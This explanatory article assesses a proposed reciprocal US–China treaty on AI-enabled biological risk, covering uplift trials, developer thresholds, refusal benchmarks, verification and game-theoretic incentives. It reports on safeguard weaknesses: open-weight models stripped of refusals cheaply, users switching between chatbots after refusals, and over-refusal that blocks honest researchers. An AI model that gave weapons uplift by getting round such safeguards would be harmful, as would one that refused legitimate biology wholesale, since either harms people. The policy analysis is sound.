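# Reciprocal treaties between rival states on AI and biological risk

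## What would a reciprocal treaty on AI and biological risk be?

A reciprocal treaty on AI and biological risk is a proposed agreement between rival states, above all the United States and China. Each state would pass laws to keep AI from helping anyone make biological weapons, and would let the other check that companies and laboratories on its territory obey them. No such treaty is in force, and no single published draft seems to contain all of these parts. A description of one therefore has to draw on older arms control, proposals for AI treaties in general, and a growing number of appeals to governments about AI and biology.

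Some of those appeals come from people who otherwise compete. Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who run the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, jointly called for laws to prevent the use of AI to create bioweapons, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, issued a joint statement on biosecurity with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (NTI, 2026). Two months later a London meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked states to recognise AI-enabled biological misuse as a common threat and commit to preventing it, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). None of these appeals binds a government, and in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) dismisses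 the calls for an agreement as "disconnected from reality", mainly because he sees no sign that China and Russia want to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States.

### The AI systems at issue

Two kinds of AI system would fall under such a treaty. General language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on vast amounts of text and can explain a scientific method, plan an experiment, write computer code or help a user work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Biological design tools are trained on biological data instead, and they predict or propose proteins or genetic sequences. AlphaFold, probably the best known, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids. Evo 2 works on DNA and was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes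 how researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen of the resulting viruses were viable in the laboratory. The review also cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, so the tools are not confined to two rival states.

Chatbots and design tools are hard to separate cleanly because a language model can operate a design tool on a user's behalf. A developer can set up the model as an agent, meaning that it can call other software and act on the results. A treaty with separate rules for chatbots and design tools would have to cover systems that combine the two.

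Chatbots and biological design tools are both dual-use: they are useful for legitimate science or medicine and also for causing harm. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research institute RAND (2026), gives the example of a model that reasons well about biological systems, which can support research, diagnostics and teaching but could yield harmful insights in the wrong hands. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein design tools to predict how the virus might escape immunity, and such models helped to speed up work on vaccines. The same predictions could help someone trying to make a more evasive virus. The worries about chatbots and design tools differ somewhat. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* distinguishes the risk that easier access to knowledge and troubleshooting help could let more people attempt known harms from the risk that design tools might one day enable pathogens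 worse than any in nature.

Much of the argument over controls concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so a thief who copied a commercial chatbot's weights could run it on rented computers, where its developer couldn't monitor it. An open-weight model, such as Evo 2, is one whose weights anyone may download.

Safeguards are the measures that stop misuse of a model, such as refusals, filters, access checks and security of the weights. A filter might, for example, block a request for help with a dangerous virus before it reaches the chatbot. Every such measure also hinders some legitimate science. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how well models refuse dangerous biological requests, describes developers as choosing between refusing broad areas of biology, which also shuts out honest researchers, and a permissive approach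 that may let dangerous material through. Chan and colleagues argue that the methods developers use to control chatbots' behaviour transfer poorly to biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a biological model, instead left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Another team later recovered a modest part of the missing ability by training the published model further.

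Red-teaming means trying to make a model give harmful help, to find its weaknesses before others do. A developer might pay virologists to pose as ill-intentioned users for a week and report every answer that should have been a refusal. In an audit, someone other than the developer checks whether the developer followed stated rules. For example, an official might compare a company's records with the law and discover that the company left its filter off for a month. A red team may find weaknesses in a model even though its developer broke no rule, and if the rules are poor, a company with a dangerous model may pass an audit. A treaty would probably need both red-teaming and audits.

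### What the Biological Weapons Convention already bans

States have already banned biological weapons themselves through the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, to destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful use, and not to help anyone else obtain them, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

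The ban depends on what the microbes and toxins are for. It covers those whose kind or amount cannot be justified by disease prevention, protection or some other peaceful aim, so a vaccine laboratory may lawfully hold a microbe that would be illegal in a weapons plant. It applies to these agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it would also cover a pathogen that someone designed with AI for use as a weapon. A new treaty would deal with the help that AI might give in developing such a weapon, since the weapon itself is already banned.

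Nearly every state belongs to the BWC. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) counts 189 members. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The governments that matter most to any new agreement have all accepted the prohibition. The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom are the treaty's depositaries, which receive the formal papers of states that join. China acceded on 15 November 1984, according to its foreign ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026).

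Verification is how one party to an agreement gains confidence that another is complying, which in practice usually means detecting violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses much the same definition and treats enforcement, or what happens to a violator once caught, as a separate problem. The BWC has no formal process for inspections or verification, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies*, and negotiations to add one failed. Under a 1986 decision, members are supposed to submit yearly declarations about such things as their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. A member that suspects another of a violation may also complain to the UN Security Council. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation, according to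 the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. The procedure is therefore close to useless against the states in question here.

### Three things people mean by an AI treaty

Some people who call for an AI treaty want limits on AI development itself. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay in the online magazine Persuasion, argues for banning AI systems vastly more capable than humans. Most proposals are less sweeping. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent proposals and found that most would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", so the strictest proposal would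 apply to models trained with a ten-thousandth of that computation. A few proposals add a limit above which nobody may build a model. Scholefield and colleagues favour a threshold above which developers must submit to audits of their models, information security and governance, with a network of government institutes able to halt development if the risks are unacceptable.

Limits based on the computation used to train a model would address biological danger only indirectly. They don't measure what the model can do in virology, and a specialised design tool may need far less computation than a leading chatbot.

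Exchanging information requires much less of governments. In its account of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the chance of accidental escalation. She notes that they include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either side's AI work. The BWC's yearly declarations are also confidence-building measures.

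The reciprocal treaty is an agreement on common safeguards, which falls between these. Developers could train models of any size, provided they filter them, red-team them and guard the weights to an agreed standard. Each state would enforce that standard through its own law, since companies answer to national courts and regulators.

Part of the design already exists in international law. Article IV of the BWC obliges each member to take the national measures needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory. Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to have effective laws against the acquisition of such weapons by non-state actors, meaning people or groups, such as terrorist groups, that act for no government. A reciprocal treaty would extend these obligations to AI models and give each state the right to examine how another applies its law.

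### Three dangers, and how far safeguards reach

Common safeguards are best suited to preventing misuse by non-state actors. A terrorist group is unlikely to train a leading model of its own. It would use someone else's, and the developer's safeguards would hinder it unless the weights were free to download. UNODA sees a growing risk that such groups will obtain and use biological weapons. Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that misuse of open-weight models is a shared threat to all states, which gives Washington and Beijing a reason to agree on standards even while they compete.

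Specialists distinguish biosecurity, which means preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents, from biosafety, which means preventing accidental exposure or release during legitimate research. Guerra writes that AI could make both laboratory leaks and engineered pandemics more likely, and that AI "co-scientists", agents that help to plan and carry out laboratory work, could lower the barriers to dangerous experiments. Refusing or filtering requests to an AI does little to prevent accidents, because the researcher may have had every right to the answer. Laboratory rules seem a more natural remedy. Diplomatic language tends to blur the distinction. When NTI announced its joint statement with the Chinese association, for example, it referred to "accidental or deliberate misuse by non-state actors".

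A treaty on common safeguards would do little to prevent secret state weapons programmes. The Soviet Union, a depositary of the BWC, kept up an enormous bioweapons programme after ratifying the convention, and Wasil and colleagues note that it took defectors to expose it. A government that wanted such weapons could run its own models without safeguards, in facilities that inspectors of commercial developers would never enter. Chan and colleagues expect AI to give well-resourced states less relative uplift (how much better someone does at a harmful task with AI than with other sources alone) because these states already have specialists, but they add that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms for such states. The treaty would have to operate even though each rival will suspect the other of keeping an unrestricted model for its own military scientists.

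### How reciprocity would work

In a reciprocal treaty, duties and inspections bind each party because they bind the other. Suppose two rival states, A and B, pass the same law. Any developer whose model can give expert-level help with dangerous viruses must put safeguards on it, have outsiders red-team it before release, and keep records of both. Several times a year, each state's inspectors visit developers in the other to check the records and run agreed tests. Developers on both sides carry similar costs, so neither state gives the other a commercial advantage by being strict. If A turns B's inspectors away, B may stop admitting A's, which gives each state a reason to keep letting inspectors in. After an agreed period, B may also suspend its own duties.

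The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, had a similar arrangement under the START treaties, which reduced their long-range nuclear weapons. According to Wasil and colleagues, START I allowed each side to carry out routine inspections, inspect suspect activities at short notice, and keep inspectors at certain facilities around the clock. Both governments also promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring, most of it by satellite, and a joint commission handled disputes by consensus. Under the successor treaty, New START, Russia withdrew cooperation and the United States did the same. Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors in June 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

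AI safeguards would be harder to inspect than missiles. A missile is large, and inspectors can still count it on their next visit, but a company can change a filter in minutes and copy a model's weights onto a few storage drives.

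## How much does AI add to the danger of a biological attack?

Governments would have little reason to accept such awkward inspections unless AI makes a biological attack appreciably more likely or more deadly. It would be unethical to run an experiment that followed someone from first questioning a chatbot to causing an outbreak, so researchers have measured parts of that process. They have most carefully measured whether a chatbot helps novices do laboratory work.

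### A laboratory trial with novices

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for a randomised controlled trial (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. The trial therefore tested how much the models could help, but not how well their safeguards worked.

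Participants worked alone and without instruction for eight weeks, four hours a day, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a stand-in virus that makes cells glow green. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the chatbot group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

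The trial had only nine successes in total, so it had little power to detect a difference between the groups. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of chatbots runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for far more successes, about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the chatbot group, and they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably no large effect.

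The researchers then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that chatbot users were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and values below 1, which would mean the chatbot made success less likely. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

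The chatbot group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. 69% of chatbot users succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. An attacker could keep working after eight weeks, so getting further in that time may matter even if few people finish.

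Participants' chat logs help to explain why the benefit was small. The chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often proposed the wrong sequences and materials. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the answers often looked plausible, which makes mistakes hard for a novice to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. The participants may also have got less from the models than practised users would, since 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

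Results from tests on a computer are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts using only the internet had taken four of the same tests, and the novices with models beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 hard troubleshooting questions, leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, says he helped run it because scores like these left it unclear whether a novice could do anything new in a real laboratory.

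Hong and colleagues suggest one reason for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, and an expert can tell good suggestions from bad ones, but a novice may not know what to ask. If that is right, the trial provides little evidence of how much a trained biologist gains. It also can't establish how much newer models help novices, because it used models from mid-2025. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier systems could do. There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

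The trial also left out steps an attacker could not avoid. Participants worked in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. So the results probably overstate how close the successful novices came to being able to make a virus on their own.

### What the developers report

Much of the remaining evidence comes from the AI companies. When they release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which describes their safety tests and conclusions. Anthropic sorts chemical and biological dangers into two levels. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known weapon. The higher level, CB-2, covers help to experts and efforts to make novel weapons, which could be worse than any that exist. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

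When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. Anthropic calls this decision precautionary. A company can therefore treat a model as having reached the threshold even if no one has shown that it would help an attacker succeed. For this reason, the system cards and the trial conflict less than they first appear to. The trial found no large benefit for novices, and the companies say only that they can no longer rule one out from their tests.

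OpenAI and Google use other scales. *BioTIER*, which summarises the position in July 2026, notes that OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" in biological and chemical capability. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for weapons of mass destruction, although Gemini 3 Pro reached a lower alert threshold and Google added precautions for both. These labels can't be used to rank the models, because each company wrote its own thresholds, chose most of its own tests and judged the results. Each company also had a commercial interest in the outcome.

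Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols relevant to making viruses and bacteria, according to the Hindustan Times. A group of biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that several products had given them detailed and alarming answers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said one chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. The experts' accounts show that safeguards fail, but not how much an attacker would gain, because they don't compare people using chatbots with people using only the internet.

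### Viruses designed with AI

The best evidence about biological design tools comes from the bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) that researchers designed with Evo 2 and its predecessor.

The team, led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, trained the models further on genomes from one family of phages and used them to generate thousands of candidate genomes. It picked 302 for laboratory testing and built 285 of them, 16 of which were viable, according to *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) adds that some of the 16 were better at killing bacteria than a well-known natural phage, and that a mixture of them worked against bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage. The aim was medical, since such phages might treat infections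 that antibiotics no longer cure.

Press accounts presented the work as a first when the journal *Science* published it on 6 August 2026. Hie told reporters that generative AI had never before designed a complete genome, according to Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature*. If so, the first came in 2025, when the team posted the work as a preprint, a manuscript that other scientists have not yet reviewed. *PhageBench* (2026), a test of language models on phage genomes, dates the preprint to September 2025. The *Science* publication brought peer review and a wider audience to a result that specialists had known about for almost a year, so treating it as a new jump in capability would count the same result twice.

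The experiment establishes that a model can write a whole working viral genome that differs measurably from anything in nature. One phage differed enough from its nearest relative that it might count as a new species. But about 94% of the genomes the team built failed, and people built and tested them in a well-equipped laboratory. They also worked with a very small genome and could test each design on harmless bacteria. Finding out whether a new virus would spread among people would be far harder.

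Chan and colleagues state that no published study has taken a novel human pathogen from AI design to laboratory validation, though they think the barriers between designing a pathogen and making it are shrinking. In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the presenter calls the phage result a warning sign. That seems fair if the warning is about what skilled teams might do later, but the experiment provides no evidence that a novice could do anything similar.

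A language model that could run the design tools for its user might change that. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven language models as agents. Many scored at or near 80% when asked which tool suited a given function, but all did worse when the question was set in a realistic research scenario. The agents could operate two design tools on simple tasks, but most did so unreliably, and giving them more biological detail didn't consistently help. The closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, often refused or triggered a filter. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may make the tools easier for non-experts to use, but they tested only the first stages of that use.

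### Safeguards on American and Chinese models

A reciprocal treaty would matter less if one side's models were already well guarded and the other's were not, or if nobody could tell how well guarded either side's models were. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the most direct published comparison of these safeguards. In May 2026 it put the same 141 requests to 19 models (12 American, 6 Chinese and 1 French), five times each. The requests came in sets of three. Each set described one protein-design task and changed only the target, from a harmless human protein, to a protein from a more dangerous microbe, to one from a toxin or a tightly regulated pathogen. A panel of other AI models classified the answers.

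Outright refusals ranged from 0.1% of answers for one model to 94.6% for another. The developer's country did not predict the refusal rate. If country made no difference, a gap between countries as large as the one observed would still appear by chance about 39% of the time. However, with so few models, the test could easily miss a real difference, and the American models split into a strict cluster and a lenient one.

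The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's service as for the rest. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, which suggests to Weidener and colleagues that the refusals came more from the service around the model than from the model's assessment of each case. To check such a safeguard, an inspector would have to test the service as customers receive it.

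A high refusal rate does not necessarily mean a good safeguard. Grok 4.20, from the American company xAI, was best at separating the riskiest requests from the harmless ones but ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Three models failed to refuse even 15 requests that the researchers had included as ones any model should refuse.

*RefusalBench* has limits as evidence for negotiators. Its researchers work for a company that applies AI to science, and they mainly wanted to learn which models obstruct legitimate research. They didn't test how well each model resists a user determined to get round its refusals. They also reached every model through an online service, so an inspector can't use their results to judge how a downloaded and altered copy would behave. Several of the Chinese models and some of the American ones are open-weight, and in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026)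 Guerra reports that her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from open-weight models almost as capable as the best closed ones.

Other tests suggest that safeguards are patchy everywhere. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) evaluated 16 pairings of a model with software that lets it act as an agent. The systems missed many tasks that concealed a biological hazard, while the companies' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction reached the model. In the study of novices doing computer-based tasks, about 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work despite the safeguards.

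*BioTIER* contains 542 requests written by 15 specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public and answer the other 144. The paper warns of "safeguard arbitrage", in which a user whom one model refuses asks another. This is probably the best argument in this evidence for common standards. If users can switch between American and Chinese chatbots in a minute, either country gains little from having stricter safeguards than the other.

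### Why an attack may remain hard, and the reply

Sceptics accept that chatbots know a lot of biology but doubt that a lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back. Guerra, who is not a sceptic about the danger, describes information from a model as "one small step" on a long pathway. Someone would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and could fail at any of these steps. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, tells the Hindustan Times that putting genetic material into cells does not reliably yield a virus. A virologist learns from practice why an experiment failed and what to change next time. The results of the novice trial fit this view, since about 94% of people failed at a simplified version of the work, whether or not they had a chatbot.

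Those who worry more reply that the Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to diagnose failed experiments, and that models now beat most specialists on it. They add that the trial tested people who couldn't tell good advice from bad, but a graduate student with a grievance could, and people with some training far outnumber experts in dangerous viruses. RAND (2026) argues that AI is lowering operational and motivational barriers as well as technical ones. A person who would once have given up, or never started, might persist with an assistant that always has another suggestion. This last point is plausible, but no experiment has tested it.

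Forecasters fall somewhere between the two camps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, specialists and people with strong forecasting records estimated that a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial would correspond to a doubled likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. They evidently expect the other obstacles to offset much of the gain in laboratory skill. A doubled risk of an event that might kill millions would still be very serious. Their figures deserve some caution, because the same groups overestimated how many novices would succeed in the actual trial, predicting 12% without chatbots and 27% with them.

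The published evidence suggests that the sceptics were largely right about complete beginners using mid-2025 models. Their case is weaker for people with some training, whom nobody has tested in a comparable trial, and it weakens further as models get better at troubleshooting.

### What the evidence means for a treaty

Nearly all of this evidence concerns misuse by non-state actors, which common safeguards are best suited to address. The novice trial, the CB-1 threshold and the refusal tests are all about whether someone without a state's resources could get dangerous help. None of them measures whether AI makes laboratory accidents more likely. The phage work and the CB-2 threshold concern skilled teams, so they have some bearing on state programmes. RAND similarly says that losing access to information and materials may stop lone individuals, while well-funded groups or states may respond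 only to higher costs or a greater chance of being caught. It also finds that several of its recommended measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

The size of the risk remains very uncertain, but waiting for better proof is also risky. Active Site finished the laboratory work for its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Two new models came out during the eight-week trial. If a treaty imposed duties only once a trial had shown that a model helped attackers, the duties would always take effect after the model's release, and often after its successor's.

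The companies' own standard avoids that delay by applying safeguards once tests can no longer rule out that a model would give serious help with an attack. It would also restrict many models that turn out to be harmless, and honest biologists would have some of their requests refused. Two rival governments could reasonably accept that tradeoff without agreeing on how likely an attack is, but they would have to agree on which tests count and who runs them, both of which the developers mostly decide at present.

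## Why might rivals gain from binding themselves to the same safeguards?

Two governments can disagree about how likely an attack is and still both gain from a treaty, because a contagious pathogen can spread beyond the country where it is released. Suppose someone in country B uses a poorly guarded model to help make a contagious agent and starts an outbreak. Travellers then carry the disease to country A, whose own safeguards made no difference because the attacker never used its models. A can reduce this risk only by getting B to change its laws, and B depends on A in the same way. If both states tighten their laws, each faces less risk from attackers at home and from attackers in the other country.

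The models cross borders too. Even an agent that doesn't spread between people, such as a toxin, could harm state A if an attacker there used a model from state B. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, reports that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers access many models, grew from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang contrasts AI with nuclear arsenals, which a handful of states hold in known places under chains of command.

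Writers in both countries make this shared-risk argument. The Diplomat (2024) cites COVID-19 as evidence of what an infectious agent can do "whatever its provenance", a useful qualification because Washington and Beijing have argued bitterly over the virus's origin. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that the pandemic cost the American economy roughly $26 billion a day at its peak. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists biological research among the fields in which trouble in one country can quickly spread to others.

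Rival states can share a risk and still fail to act on it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the equivalent problem for companies, which tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who aren't their customers, because the company pays and strangers get much of the benefit. A government that pays for safeguards likewise protects foreigners who contribute nothing, and it may also slow its own companies down.

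### An example with invented figures

The figures below, in billions of dollars a year, are invented to illustrate the incentives.

Each of two rival states can impose safeguards or do without them. A state without safeguards adds an expected loss of 10 to itself and another 10 to its rival. An expected loss is the damage multiplied by its probability, so 10 could stand for a 1% chance each year of an outbreak that does 1,000 in damage to each state. In this simplified example, safeguards remove all the expected loss that the state was causing, but the state loses 4 by imposing them. A state that acts alone loses a further 8 in competitive position, because its models come out later or refuse more requests, so some customers go to the rival.

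If both states adopt safeguards, each loses 4 from implementing them and ends the year at −4. If neither does, each loses 10 from its own lack of safeguards and 10 from the other's, and ends at −20. A state that adopts safeguards alone loses 4 from implementing them, 10 from its rival's lack of safeguards, and 8 in competitive position, and ends at −22. Its rival loses only 10, from its own lack of safeguards, and ends at −10.

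Neither state gains by cheating on a partner that complies, since −4 is better than −10. But if the other state does nothing, acting alone is slightly worse than doing nothing as well (−22 against −20). Each state's best choice therefore depends on what it expects of the other. Let p be the probability that the rival acts:

- Acting gives −4p − 22(1 − p), which equals 18p − 22.
- Doing nothing gives −10p − 20(1 − p), which equals 10p − 20.

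The two are equal when p is 0.25, and acting is better when p is higher. So a government should impose safeguards if it sees more than a one-in-four chance that its rival will.

Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) retells the story from Rousseau that gave the stag hunt its name. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but any of them may chase the rabbit for fear that another will. Voicing this fear makes matters worse, because it gives the others a reason to expect desertion.

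Rival states can get stuck in the same way. If each expects the other to do nothing, both do nothing, and each loses 16 a year more than it needs to. Neither can escape this by acting alone. If Lewis is right that China and Russia show no sign of wanting serious talks on AI's risks, Washington might reasonably put p below 0.25.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the same model to a race to build superintelligence. It concludes that verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation, because it only has to lift each side's confidence in the other's compliance above a threshold. In the example, inspections that left a government 60% confident would be enough. The paper adds that the threshold falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. In the example, that holds only if the gap widens because of the harm a state does to itself.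 Raising that harm from 10 to 11 lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.125. If the harm from the rival's negligence rises instead, the threshold doesn't change, because a state suffers that harm whatever it does itself. Greater fear of a rival's models therefore makes a treaty more valuable without giving a government any extra reason to guard its own models.

The two states need not be equally dangerous. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that China's open models are riskier than American ones, citing an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 rejected requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. *RefusalBench* found no clear difference by country, so the claim is open to doubt. If it is true, one state's missing safeguards might add a loss of 15 to each side, while the other's add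 only 5. The state with the riskier models should then adopt safeguards even if its rival does nothing, because it saves 15 and gives up only 12. Its rival should follow once it sees this. ChinaTalk similarly argues that China may have more reason than the United States to check orders for custom DNA.

### When the states need verification

If the cost of safeguards rises to 12 and nothing else changes, both states still prefer mutual safeguards (−12 each) to none (−20 each). But a state whose rival complies can now gain 2 by cheating, ending at −10 instead of −12. Its own safeguards would cost it 12 and prevent only 10 of damage to itself, while the other 10 they prevent would have fallen on the rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

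If the cost is again 4 but the competitive loss is 3 instead of 8, a state that imposes safeguards alone ends at −17, which is better than the −20 it would get by doing nothing. Each state should then impose safeguards in its own interest, with or without a treaty.

| Invented case | Both act | Neither acts | A state acts alone | Its rival acts alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 4, competitive loss 8 | −4 | −20 | −22 | −10 | Act if the rival probably will (p above 0.25) |
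| Cost 12, competitive loss 8 | −12 | −20 | −30 | −10 | Cheat, unless the rival can catch it |
| Cost 4, competitive loss 3 | −4 | −20 | −17 | −10 | Act in any event |

Verification matters most when safeguards cost 12, because that is the only case in which a state gains by cheating on a partner that complies. When safeguards cost 4 and the competitive loss is 8, inspections only reassure each side that the other has complied, as both wanted to do anyway. When the competitive loss is 3, neither side needs inspections.

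Verification discourages cheating only if a state caught cheating faces a penalty. Suppose a state drops its own safeguards when it catches its rival cheating, which leaves the rival at −20 for the year instead of −10. A one-in-five chance of detection is then enough to cancel the gain of 2 from cheating. The threat is believable because a state that kept its safeguards alone would be at −30 and does better by dropping them. A real government might prefer a penalty that doesn't expose its own population to more risk, though, such as trade restrictions.

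Inspections also cost money. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models an agreement between two leading powers to pause AI development. He finds that they can sustain it only if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either gains from cooperating. With safeguards at 12, that ceiling would be 8 a year for each state. In Gan's main example, which also uses illustrative figures, the agreement can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The agreement can't last indefinitely because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a state that cheated could catch up faster and its rival would have less time to respond.

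How quickly a breach is detected probably matters less for safeguards than for a pause, since switching off a filter doesn't put a state ahead in a race. Speed still matters for one kind of breach, a company publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because an inspector who finds out a month later can't get them back.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that verification makes AI agreements between two states more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treats the ability to tell cooperation from defection as one of the general conditions for cooperation between states.

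Nobody has measured which row of the table is most accurate, and a single treaty could contain clauses that fit every row. Filtering requests to a chatbot probably puts little burden on a developer. A ban on publishing the weights of capable models could hurt China considerably, because its companies rely heavily on open release. Negotiators might therefore find that the weights clause needs a lot of inspection and the filtering clause hardly any.

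### Contingent and demonstrated cooperation

ChinaTalk distinguishes contingent cooperation from demonstrated cooperation, a distinction that fits these cases fairly well. Contingent cooperation works only if both sides act at the same time. ChinaTalk's example is arms control, where a state that limits itself while its rival secretly cheats ends up weaker. In demonstrated cooperation, each side independently does something it wants to do anyway and provides evidence that it did. Trust builds as both sides repeat this.

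Rivals need contingent cooperation when a safeguard carries a competitive loss of 12, but demonstrated cooperation is enough when the loss is only 3. ChinaTalk places checks on DNA orders in the second category. It cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that each pound Britain spends on such checks averts £3.50 of losses. If that is roughly right, a government has reason to require them whatever its rivals do.

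The original case, with a cost of 4 and a competitive loss of 8, lies between the two. Each state prefers not to adopt the safeguards alone, but one could persuade the other by going first. Suppose A believes that B will do nothing unless A goes first. If A does so, its payoff rises from −20 to −4 if B follows and falls to −22 if B doesn't. Risking 2 to gain 16 makes sense if A sees more than a one-in-nine chance that B will follow.

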